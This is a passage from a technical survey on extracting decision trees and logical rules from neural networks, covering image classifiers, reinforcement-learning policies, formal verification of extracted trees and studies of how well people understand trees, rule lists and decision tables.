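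Their method removes one connection at a time, retrains, and restores the connection if accuracy has dropped by more than 1%. A second treatment pushes hidden units towards fully on or fully off, which are 1 and −1 in these networks. It adds a penalty for each unit,

ρ log(ρ/a) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − a)),

where a is the unit's average absolute activation and ρ is a target of 0.99. The penalty is 0 when a is 0.99, 0.07 when it is 0.9 and 0.64 when it is 0.5. Training raises the weight of this penalty in small steps until accuracy starts to fall.

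González and colleagues tested the treatments on 20 Boolean functions with 6 to 14 inputs. Without retraining, DeepRED's rules were not significantly more accurate than C4.5's. When both methods had a quarter of the input combinations, DeepRED beat C4.5 on 16 of 20 functions after pruning, and on 14 of 19 after both treatments. The networks had been trained on every combination, so the experiment measures how well the rules recover a function the network has already learned, not how well they would predict new cases if the network were also trained on incomplete data.

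The intermediate rules also became simpler. In one example, before the treatments, DeepRED needed four rules with two to four conditions each to describe one hidden unit. After both treatments, each unit it used in the first hidden layer represented a single input or a pair of inputs, such as "x1 and x3".

Pruning alone concentrated the network's logic in fewer units, which then relied on intermediate activations. As a result, accuracy fell clearly when the rules could only test whether a unit was above or below zero. Pushing the units on or off before pruning prevented this, but then fewer connections could be pruned. With either treatment, the rules extracted for the odd-number function still did no better than chance on new combinations.

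### Networks that are formulas

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) trains networks that can be read as logical formulas without fitting a tree. Łukasiewicz logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x or y" is min(1, x + y), and "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1). A unit that limits its total to the range from 0 to 1 can compute these exactly. With two weights of 1, a bias of 0 gives "or" and a bias of −1 gives "and".

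The difficulty is getting every weight to reach −1, 0 or 1. Leandro compares three training methods, one of which adds a penalty containing w²(1 − w²), which is zero only at those three values. After training, some units still do not match a single "and" or "or", so the formula has to approximate them.

The best runs are impressive. On MONK-3, an artificial problem about robots, a network settled in six steps on the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which was right on 97.2% of test cases. A formula for heart disease used 5 of 22 features and was right on 85.0%. It combines two signs of health:

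- low blood pressure, a normal exercise trace and no narrowed vessels
- a high maximum heart rate, no narrowed vessels and chest pain with symptoms

The output is 1 minus the sum of the degrees to which the two signs hold, with a minimum of 0. If each holds to degree 0.5, the output is 0, but if only one did, the output would be 0.5. A reader can check this by hand, but has to remember that "and" and "or" do not work as they do in everyday logic.

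Typical runs were much less accurate. Even with the best training method for each data set, average accuracy across runs was only 60% to 71% on the six data sets. On heart disease, the method that produced the 85% formula scored 60.0% in all ten runs, the same as predicting that everyone is healthy, so the formula apparently comes from a different run. Leandro does not compare the formulas' accuracy with that of ordinary decision trees.

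A network can also start from a tree, as KBANN started from an expert's rules. *TreePIN²* (2026) turns a fitted tree's questions and leaves into a network's starting weights. The initial network has one hidden pathway for each leaf, but training then adjusts the weights and can make the network differ from the tree.

### Does this explain the right model?

Retraining a network so that a small tree fits it produces a different model. If a lender has already used the original network to refuse applicants, a tree fitted to the retrained network does not explain those refusals. A lender that rents its network cannot retrain it.

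The objection has less force for a developer who has not yet deployed a network. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, call extraction from an ordinary network "somewhat ill-posed", because its training did not encourage simplicity and a small tree has to oversimplify it. If several networks are about equally accurate, the developer might as well choose one that is easier to describe. In the 2017 sepsis tests, a moderate penalty cut the total path length from 94.2 to 61.0, while the AUC for ventilators rose slightly, from 87.8% to 88.1%.

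One objection is that a tree good enough to explain the network could be used in its place. Wu and colleagues answer that the network should be able to give a different output from the tree on difficult cases, so they do not want perfect fidelity. But the tree then explains exactly those cases wrongly. A hospital could run both models and treat any decision on which they differ as unexplained, which in these tests would usually mean about one case in ten.

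### How large the networks have been

The largest network in the 2017 tests had 54,700 weights and biases. The networks in the regional tests had five hidden layers, with 128, 128, 128, 64 and 64 units. González and colleagues' networks had at most 45 hidden units, and Leandro's largest problem had 111 inputs. Leandro warns that the training method behind the MONK-3 formula is impractical for very large networks.

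Tree regularization is also hard to scale to large networks, because the surrogate takes every weight of the main network as an input. With 25 hidden units and 54,700 inputs, the surrogate needs about 1.4 million weights. For a network with a billion weights, the same design would need 25 billion. Even in the 2017 tests, the penalty increased the time for one pass through the data from 822 to 2,015 seconds on sepsis and from 2,117 to 3,977 on speech, though retraining the surrogate less often reduces the added time. Wu and colleagues also leave open how to handle inputs that mean little to a person individually, such as the pixels of an image.

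## Can trees over learned concepts explain image classifiers?

Testing a single pixel reveals little about what a photograph shows. If a dog moves slightly to the left, most of the pixels can change while the correct label stays the same, so a tree over pixels needs separate branches for different positions, sizes and lighting. MNIST digits are an easy case because they are small and centred. Even so, *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN* (Bologna and Fossati, 2020) reports 89.3% accuracy for a C4.5 tree trained on the labels, compared with 99.4% for a convolutional network. On small grey images of skin lesions, the tree reached 69.8% and the network 81.9%.

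Rules about pixels can match a network closely if there are enough of them. Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025), in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, build a rule for each training image by repeatedly adding the pixel threshold that most improves agreement with the network, then keep enough rules to cover all the images. For MNIST, this method needed about 6,080 rules and reached a fidelity of 96.4%. DeepRED's rules for MNIST also used pixels and were even longer.

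A tree can instead test for things the network has detected. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs. If a filter responds to wheels, the tree can use it to test for a wheel and get the same answer wherever the car is. But the filter is part of the network, so a reader also needs to know what the filter responds to.

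### Rules over filters

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi's *ERIC* (2020) treats each filter as one concept. It converts the filter's response to "on" or "off" and extracts rules about which filters are on for each class. People then name each filter by looking at pictures of what it responds to. How well the rules match the network depends on which layers the method converts and how many.

NeSyFOLD, a 2024 method by Padalkar and colleagues, lets a filter represent several concepts and names them automatically. However, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues point out in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (2025) that someone must first mark the objects in the images, such as the beds in pictures of bedrooms. The names can also be incomplete. A filter called "bed" might respond to striped fabric as well, and the rule would not show this.

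Bologna and Fossati trace conditions on filter responses back to pixels instead of naming what the filters detect. On MNIST, they first extracted 1,570 rules about filter responses, averaging 11.6 conditions each, which agreed with a near-exact copy of the network on 98.3% of test digits. For each rule, they then extracted pixel rules that predict whether an image satisfies it. The four rules they illustrate needed between 124 and 218 pixel rules each. At that rate, the full set would need more than 190,000, which brings back the original problem of explaining the classifier in terms of pixels.

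Individual rules can still be informative. One rule for benign skin lesions tested pixels in the top left corner, far from most lesions. Many benign images were dark there, which Bologna and Fossati suggest could be due to how the pictures were taken. If so, the rule relies on a shortcut like those Trustee exposed in network traffic.

### Which layers have short rules?

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested whether short rules for hidden units exist at all. They look for an M-of-N condition that predicts when a unit is on from the units that feed into it:

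1. Choose the activation threshold for the unit that reveals most about the network's final answer.
2. For each incoming unit, choose the threshold that best predicts whether the first unit is above its own. Reverse the condition if the connecting weight is negative.
3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights. For every N, take the N strongest and try each possible M.
4. Keep the rule with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

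Sorting reduces the search from exponential to quadratic in the number of inputs. The sorted search finds the best rule if every combination of input values can occur, but may miss it when inputs are correlated.

A rule that requires at least M of N conditions expands into ordinary rules with M × C(N, M) conditions in total, and its complexity is based on the logarithm of that number. For one unit in a network that classifies clothing, the most accurate rule was "at least 5 of 13", which expands to 6,435 conditions. A mild penalty on complexity led to "at least 3 of 4", with 12 conditions and 1.7 times as many errors. A heavy penalty left a single condition and about five times as many errors.

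The rules for the final layer, which turns 128 or more hidden activations into a score for each class, were short and accurate. With β = 0.1, they matched the network's output units 98.7% of the time on MNIST, 98.8% on clothing and 99.9% on faces. Some rules used as few as three of 128 units. If each MNIST rule decides whether an image is one particular digit, always answering "no" would be right about 90% of the time, and 98.7% is a large improvement on that.

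The internal layers were much harder to describe with rules. In the two MNIST networks trained in the usual way, the hardest was the 128-unit layer just before the output, whose units appear in the final layer's short rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many of this layer's inputs are too weak individually to be included in a rule but matter together. They tested each layer using the network's true activations as inputs, so a chain of rules from pixels to answer would accumulate more errors than these tests show.

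The search does not always find short rules for the final layer either. When the earlier layers came from an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input), it found no accurate rules of any length. Odense and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that a more thorough search might do better.

They also altered 1,000 digits to fool the MNIST network. The network got all of them wrong, but the most complex rules classified 376 correctly. They see this as a possible defence against such attacks. However, it also means that the rules disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of these images, which is a warning for anyone using the rules to explain the network.

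Binary networks, whose weights and activations are limited to 1 and −1, make part of this search unnecessary. Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that each hidden unit in such a network is already much like an M-of-N condition. This makes the calculation easier to write down, but the conditions still refer to other unnamed units.

### Training filters to respond to parts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, change the network so that its filters are easier to name. During training, they reward each filter in the top convolutional layer for responding at one place in the image or nowhere. This favors parts that appear once, such as a bird's head, over textures, which usually repeat across the image. Training needs no part labels, and the researchers match filters to parts afterwards.

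For a single image, the layers above these filters act approximately as a linear formula,

score ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + b,

where x₁ is the strength of the first filter's response and g₁ is how much the score depends on it. Their product is the filter's contribution. In one illustration, a head filter contributes 2.32% and a feet filter 0.72%.

The tree for a category such as "bird" starts with one leaf for each training image of a bird, and each leaf holds its image's weights g. The algorithm repeatedly merges groups with similar weights, balancing the number of groups against how well they still distinguish birds from other images. Each merged group keeps only the filters that matter most, so one group might depend mainly on filters for heads and another on filters for wings.

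To place a new image in this tree, the method calculates the image's weights from the network and follows the most similar group at each level, rather than testing the image itself. The tree therefore cannot replace the network, and the survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) describes it as a way to explain predictions rather than to classify images.

Zhang and colleagues measured how closely a group's filter contributions overlap with an image's actual ones, where 1 is a perfect match. They also used the groups' formulas as classifiers. These are the results for birds with VGG-16, a standard network, which was 96.5% accurate itself:

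| Level of the tree | Groups | Match with contributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.21 | 91.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.26 | 92.2% |
| 10 | 64 | 0.28 | 88.3% |
| 50 | 230 | 0.33 | 88.6% |
| 100 | 430 | 0.37 | 88.9% |
| Leaves | one per image | 1.00 | 85.3% |

The leaves match perfectly only because each one stores an image's own weights. At the second level, which has few enough groups to read, the match ranged from 0.21 to 0.47 across all the networks and data sets, so those groups give a poor account of which filters mattered. The total contributions of four body parts looked better, with an average error of 1.3% of the network's score, but that is hard to judge without knowing how large the contributions were. Accuracy tends to fall at deeper levels of the tree because the algorithm looks for patterns common to birds and largely ignores other images.

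The training method does not work with the skip connections in residual networks, a widely used design in which some values bypass layers. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the filters match parts only roughly and can respond wrongly to difficult images. The approach does not explain how the lower layers recognise a head.

### A hierarchy of classes

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) turns the network's last layer into a tree and leaves the filters alone. The last layer calculates each class's score from the earlier layers' features, using a row of weights for that class. The method groups the classes with the most similar rows, then groups those groups, until a single tree contains every class. An inner node's weights are the average of the rows of the classes below it.

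A node's score is a weighted sum that uses the average of its classes' weights, so it equals the average of its classes' scores. Suppose the network gives cat a score of 6, dog 2, car 3 and truck 3. The animal node scores 4 and the vehicle node 3, which the tree converts to probabilities of 73% and 27%. As in a soft tree, the most probable path gives the answer. The tree therefore decides "Animal or vehicle?" by comparing class scores, without separately testing for fur or wheels.

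On ImageNet, the tree was 76.60% accurate, compared with 77.23% for the network it came from. Given these accuracies, its fidelity to the network could be anywhere from 54% to 99%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network was 75.9% accurate and the tree only 61.9%. Wan and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty for wrong paths through the tree, which raised the tree's accuracy to 77.1%. The resulting tree therefore describes the retrained network, not the original.

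The labels on the inner nodes may not describe why their classes are grouped together. The labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. Each node gets the most specific category that includes all its classes, so a node for cats and dogs is labeled "mammal". But the classes are grouped using the network's weights, so birds may be grouped with planes because both appear against the sky. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that WordNet has no label for a shared background.

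They tested the labels by showing a tree trained on CIFAR-10 images of classes it had never seen, such as turtles, and checking which branch it took:

| Choice | Unseen classes | Ordinary network | Tree node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.1% | 74.8% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.5% | 54.9% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.4% | 67.8% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.3% | 77.8% |

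The nodes generalised better than the ordinary network, but the "animal or vehicle" node still misclassified a quarter of the images. The comparison also favours the tree on the narrower choices, because the ordinary network can name a class that belongs to neither group. The labels in "placental or vertebrate" overlap, since placental mammals are vertebrates. The second label presumably covers birds and frogs, whose most specific shared category is "vertebrate". A label like "animal" therefore summarises the classes below the node reasonably well, but it is weak evidence that the network has a general concept of an animal.

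Such a tree can show that the network classified an image as an animal with high confidence but had low confidence about which animal. The tree doesn't explain what in the image indicated an animal, because all the layers that produce the features are still a neural network.

### Rules over patches

In December 2025, Boutay and colleagues published a method that needs no names for parts or objects. They train a small network to predict an image's class from a single patch, usually 7 by 7 pixels, and its position. A second network receives the whole image and the predictions for all its patches. The rules test these predictions and individual pixels. One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like part of a 9 and a patch near the bottom not to look like part of an 8.

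| | MNIST | Happy or other faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,825 | 7,277 | 22,233 |
| Conditions per rule | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Training images per rule | 473 | 23 | 6 |
| Test images with no rule | 2.1% | 16.0% | 24.4% |
| Reported fidelity | 99.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| Fidelity where a rule applied | 99.0% | 89.9% | 69.0% |

The last row follows from the two above it. If no rule applies to an image, Boutay and colleagues use the network's answer as the rule set's and count this as agreement. Without those images, fidelity on CIFAR-10 drops to 69%.

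A single MNIST rule can be very general. One for the digit 0 covers 3,362 training images and makes no mistakes on the images it covers. But the 1,825 MNIST rules are too many to read as a description of the whole network, and CIFAR-10 needs twelve times as many. Objects in CIFAR-10 vary in position, size and angle, and the method requires every rule to agree perfectly with the network on the training images. Extracting the CIFAR-10 rules took about 52 hours on 48 processors.

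The patch network is also hard to interpret. It predicts the right class from only 51% of MNIST patches and 33% of CIFAR-10 patches, so "looks like part of a 9" is a loose description of what it detects. One rule for trucks tests how much a patch resembles a frog and another a ship. Boutay and colleagues suggest that the truck's colours resemble those in frog pictures, and that the edge above its wheels resembles a waterline. That may be right, but confirming it would require explaining the patch network.

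### When someone else supplies the concepts

Rule sets can be far smaller when the inputs are already meaningful. When Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rule sets with a preference for fewer conditions, the sets averaged 1.5 to 2.5 conditions on breast cancer and 5.8 to 13.9 on diabetes. The breast cancer inputs were measurements derived from images of cells, so the pixels had been turned into concepts before the data reached the network. The networks had only 32 and 16 hidden units, and Kodavanti and colleagues leave convolutional networks for future work.

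Two kinds of model could supply concepts for a tree to split on when classifying ordinary photographs. A vision-language model, which learns from pictures paired with text, can score how well an image matches a phrase such as "has wheels". A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection, and people or another model can then name those features.

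Scores from a vision-language model come from a separate network, so a tree that uses them may predict the classifier's answers without describing how it reaches them. Someone also has to choose the phrases, which is a drawback of concept-based explanations in general, according to *Fidex and FidexGlo*. Features from a sparse autoencoder come from the classifier's own activations, but their names may be wrong. Editing the wheels out of some photographs, much as Jacobs and colleagues altered bytes in the VPN recordings, would test both the names and the tree.

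## Can a tree replace a network that controls an agent?

When a network steers a robot or plays a game, each action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a wrong answer about one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Such a network computes a policy, a rule that picks an action based on the current state. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, a cart on a track carries a hinged pole, and at every step the policy chooses whether to push the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error, using a reward such as one point for each step the pole stays up.

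The obvious way to copy a policy is to record the states the network visits and the actions it takes, then train a tree on them. Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 99% of those states. Even if errors were independent and the error rate stayed constant, the tree would get through 200 steps without a disagreement only 13% of the time. In practice, the error rate rises. In pole balancing, for example, a wrong push may make the pole lean further than it ever did under the network. The tree has no training data for such states, so another error becomes more likely.

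### Learning from the tree's own mistakes

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore collect data from wherever the tree goes. Their method, VIPER, works like this:

1. Run the network and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Train a CART tree on the record, giving more weight to states where a wrong action is costly.
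3. Let the tree act, and add every state it reaches to the record, labelled with what the network would have done there.
4. Train a new tree on the whole record, and repeat from step 3.
5. Return the tree that performs best in tests.

TREPAN also uses the network to label inputs, but it generates those inputs artificially, whereas VIPER collects them from the situations the tree reaches when it controls the agent. Without its weighting of examples, VIPER is the same as an older method called DAgger. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that DAgger produced better policies than copying the network's recorded actions, both on simple control problems and on simulated robots.

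The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the total if action a comes first and the network then takes over. The minimum picks out the worst action. Here is an example with two states:

| | Pole nearly upright | Pole tipping to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Times in the record | 95 | 5 |
| Network's action | left | right |
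| Future reward after that action | 100 | 100 |
| Future reward after the other action | 99 | 10 |
| Weight | 1 | 90 |
| Times × weight | 95 | 450 |

Suppose the tree is so small that it must take the same action in both states. Always pushing left agrees with the network 95% of the time but loses 450 points of future reward, while always pushing right agrees only 5% of the time but loses 95 points. VIPER draws its training sample in proportion to the last row, so 83% of the sample comes from the tipping state and the tree learns to push right. A tree chosen by fidelity would always push left, which is the worse policy.

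Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap between matching a policy's actions and earning its reward can be extreme. In their example, the best policy moves the agent left along a corridor, then has it turn just before the end to collect a reward. A policy that always goes left differs from the best one in a single state, but the agent misses the turn and gets no reward. If the policy always goes right, it differs from the best one in almost every state, but the agent collects nearly as large a reward at the other end.

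The performance guarantee does not cover VIPER itself, because VIPER uses CART, which is not the kind of learner the guarantee requires. When a network outputs only action probabilities, without estimates of future reward, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

### Tree sizes

On cart-pole, a tree with one question and two leaves achieved a perfect score. For the video game Pong, the network took images as input, while the tree took a few numbers describing the motion of the ball and the paddle. VIPER's tree had 769 nodes and matched the network's average of 21 points over 50 games, the maximum possible. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For 20 points, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 and the network 4,189.

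VIPER's weights seem to matter less when the tree has to be small enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared VIPER with a simplified version close to DAgger and found similar performance for small trees.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to VIPER's trees on the grounds that nobody could work through 769 nodes at every step of a game. But Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that a program could check them, and a program can handle far more nodes than a person.

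### Checking a tree by program

Each leaf of a tree covers a simple region of states and assigns one action to it. If the agent's environment also follows simple, known equations, a program can express "the agent starts safely and later fails" as a combination of linear inequalities. A solver then either finds such a case or proves that there is none.

Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check whether a tree extracted by VIPER could lose at a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a losing position, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle wavers and misses it. The original network did not lose from that position, so the extraction had introduced the fault. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed it, as did making the paddle slightly longer. After either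 repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. It only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again.

Checking a network takes longer than checking a tree. For the full Pong game, Bastani and colleagues measured how much a state could change before the policy's action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network trained on the same numerical data, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states, and the check on the fifth had not finished after an hour.

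The proof for cart-pole was much more limited, covering only the first ten steps and using a linear approximation of the physics. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) shows how little ten steps can reveal. Its program starts with a box containing every possible starting state and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece gets a single action. It calculates where each piece can go in one step, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. The boxes are slightly too large, so a tree that passes is certainly safe under the assumed physics, but one that fails might be safe too.

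König and colleagues used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees with up to 128 leaves. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and they found failures in 20 of them. One of the best-scoring trees passed the ten-step check but failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of exposing the fault.

They also used the failures to retrain trees, starting some training episodes shortly before each failure. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 and no tree reached 200 provably safe steps. On mountain car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top from every starting position, compared with 46 without the targeted episodes.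 All of these trees were trained directly with reinforcement learning, not extracted from a network.

### Does a guarantee for the tree cover the network?

A proof about a tree applies to the deployed system if the tree controls the agent. If the network stays in control, the proof may not hold wherever the two disagree. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) examine this case for teams of simulated drones. Five drones move around a 20 by 20 grid, send each other messages from a vocabulary of 128, and try to capture three targets within 200 steps.

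Farooq and Iqbal trained one CART tree per drone on 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes. The trees could use 50 features that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target or the number of drones within range. These features made a large difference. Trees of depth 15 agreed with the networks on 97.9% of held-out cases, but on only 78.2% when they had just the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes. Greater depth helped less and less:

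| Depth | Inner nodes per drone | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 91.2% |
| 12 | – | 95.4% |
| 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% |

They then translated the trees of depth 15 for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in a system with random elements. The team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. For example, the probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The team missed the requirements for capturing all three targets in time (43.8%, where the requirement was 50%) and for dividing up roles.

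These figures are estimates even for the trees. Analysing all five drones together would take too long, so PRISM analyses two at a time, and a statistical model based on simulations represents the other three. Adding up the collision probabilities for the ten pairs gives an upper limit on the team's collision probability only if each pair's probability is right. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their estimates err on the safe side.

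For the step from tree to network, they prove that

network's failure probability ≤ tree's failure probability + steps × disagreement rate.

With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the limit on collision risk is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 420%, which is uninformative because any probability is at most 100%. To guarantee a collision risk below 1%, the tree could disagree with the network on at most one decision in about 29,000, and every tree in the study disagreed far more often than that.

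Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees, and the other safety figures they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. One reason for the similarity is that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells. The networks captured all the targets in 48.2% of episodes, more often than the trees did. The networks' low collision rate is reassuring, but measuring it did not require a tree. The tree helps by showing which decisions lead to collisions. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only those branches, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

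### Trees and other readable policies

If the tree is going to replace the network anyway, a developer could skip the network and train a readable policy on the reward. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, do this with short programs made of if-then-else statements, whose conditions are weighted sums. Their program for cart-pole pushes left if

−0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity

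is above zero, and right otherwise. They compared such programs with VIPER's trees, limiting both to a depth of six (higher rewards are better):

| | Network | VIPER tree | Short program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain car | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| Lunar lander | 283 | 164 | 260 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

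The tree did slightly better than the program on two of the easier tasks and much worse on the last two. On those last two, the programs had the advantages of direct training and oblique conditions, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Even together, these are not always enough, since another method that trains oblique trees directly scored 258 on lunar lander but only 327 on cart-pole and 0 on the door task.

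Marton and colleagues trained ordinary trees directly on the reward. On lunar lander, these trees averaged −57, compared with −150 for trees extracted from a network to a depth of eight. The extracted trees were also far larger, averaging 292 nodes across the tasks against 50. But the network scored 241, so direct training recovered only part of the score lost in extraction. Larger extracted trees can do much better. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and their tree scored 233 on lunar lander, above their network's 149. On half-cheetah, however, their tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. VIPER's tree fell much less far below its network in 2018, but it had more nodes and was extracted from a far weaker network.

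Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using about 40,000 policies copied from networks. The policies included ordinary and oblique trees, linear formulas and very small networks. The researchers measured simplicity by running time and file size, not by asking people. No type was best everywhere. The best balance of reward and simplicity came from a small network on lunar lander and from a tree on Pong.

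A small tree can reveal that a policy has learned the wrong goal. Marton and colleagues trained such a tree to cross a grid containing lava, with the goal always in the same corner. The tree succeeded every time, but its splits showed that it was only following the wall and avoiding lava directly ahead. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck, as the networks did. Training with random positions fixed the problem.

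### State variables and camera images

The tasks where trees do well have a few state variables that each have a clear meaning. In cart-pole, a threshold on the pole's angle alone separates many states that need different actions. The same variables appear in the equations of motion, so a verification program can compute the next state.

The choice of variables matters even when they are all meaningful. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) extracted policies for the door task from a network trained on an 8 by 8 grid. Nine logical rules about relative positions also worked on 6 by 6 and 16 by 16 grids, while trees that tested absolute coordinates scored zero on both. Garrido-Merchán attributes the trees' failure to the coordinates, not to the use of trees. On cart-pole, which has no such relations to exploit, VIPER's trees did better than the rules.

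A network is also harder to replace when its input has more variables. Kohler and colleagues found readable policies that solved Pong from 20 numbers describing the objects on the screen, but none that solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 such numbers.

A tree can control an agent from camera images only if another program, usually a neural network, first finds the objects and measures their positions. An image consists of thousands of pixel values, none of which is a quantity like the angle of the pole. A single image also does not show speed, and no simple equation predicts the next image from the current one. A proof about the tree assumes that the other program's measurements are right, so a tree that provably never loses can still miss the ball if the object detector puts it in the wrong place.

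## Do people understand extracted trees and rules?

Papers on extraction rarely test whether people can use the results. They report measures of size instead, such as the number of leaves or rules, depth, conditions per rule or average path length. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still relies on length, checking that most of its explanations contain at most eight concepts because participants in an earlier experiment were most accurate with eight or fewer. Five rules are surely easier to read than 5,000, but among models small enough that people might read them, which one is simplest can depend on the measure used.

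### One decision in four formats

The lender's decision has already appeared as a rule set, a tree and a decision table. It can also be a rule list, where the reader uses the first rule that fits:

- no steady income: refuse
- owns a home, clean record: approve
- large debts: refuse
- owns a home: approve
- clean record: approve
- anyone else: refuse

All four formats give the same answer for every applicant, but their sizes differ:

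| | Rules, leaves or columns | Conditions written out | Average conditions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 4 | 9 | 4.38 |
| Rule list | 6 | 6 | 2.44 |
| Tree | 7 | 6 | 2.25 |
| Decision table | 7 | 23 | 2.25 |

The default answer counts as a rule in the first column. The values in the last column hold if half of all applicants have a steady income, the other facts are evenly mixed, and a reader checks the rules in order, moving to the next one as soon as a condition fails.

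The rule set has the fewest rules but needs almost twice as many checks as the tree, because a reader has to try all three rules before refusing anyone. The decision table looks the largest, but working down its rows takes no more checks than using the tree. The counts change again if identical branches can be merged. The lender's tree has the question about debts in two places, and a decision diagram can combine them, which leaves five questions instead of six. *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004) suggests such diagrams as a more concise view of extracted credit rules.

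### Which format do people use best?

Understanding a model can mean several things. A loan officer may want to follow the tree to its decision on one applicant. Predicting what the network would decide is harder, because the tree also has to match the network. An auditor needs to spot the model's errors. Either may also want to judge whether the rules are believable. A person can do one of these without another. For example, someone can easily follow the rule "approve anyone with a landline" without finding it believable.

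*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of how well people follow a model. Business students classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports that these results favoured decision tables in which each case fits exactly one column, as in the lender's table. It adds that none of the students had used any of the formats before.

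Results from other comparisons are more mixed. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games. In another study it cites, people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from a rule set than from a rule list. The lender's rule list needs fewer checks than the rule set, but each of its rules applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so no rule can be understood on its own. A third study found that people preferred trees without oblique questions, which is a drawback for the exact conversions and soft trees that depend on such questions.

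In a 2011 survey, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students for their opinions instead of measuring their performance. The students compared pairs of models produced by three tree learners and three rule learners, and judged the trees more understandable. Piltaver and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that complex models are harder to understand, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models are sometimes easier to interpret. Complexity correlated negatively with understandability in at least one of the survey's two data sets, so the survey is weak support for any general rule.

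### What makes a tree slow to use?

Piltaver and colleagues kept to trees and varied their structure. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, and had 3 to 11 leaves. Sixty-nine researchers, IT specialists and students took part, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. Performance depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
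| Say which features would have to change to reach another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check a statement about a class against the tree | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

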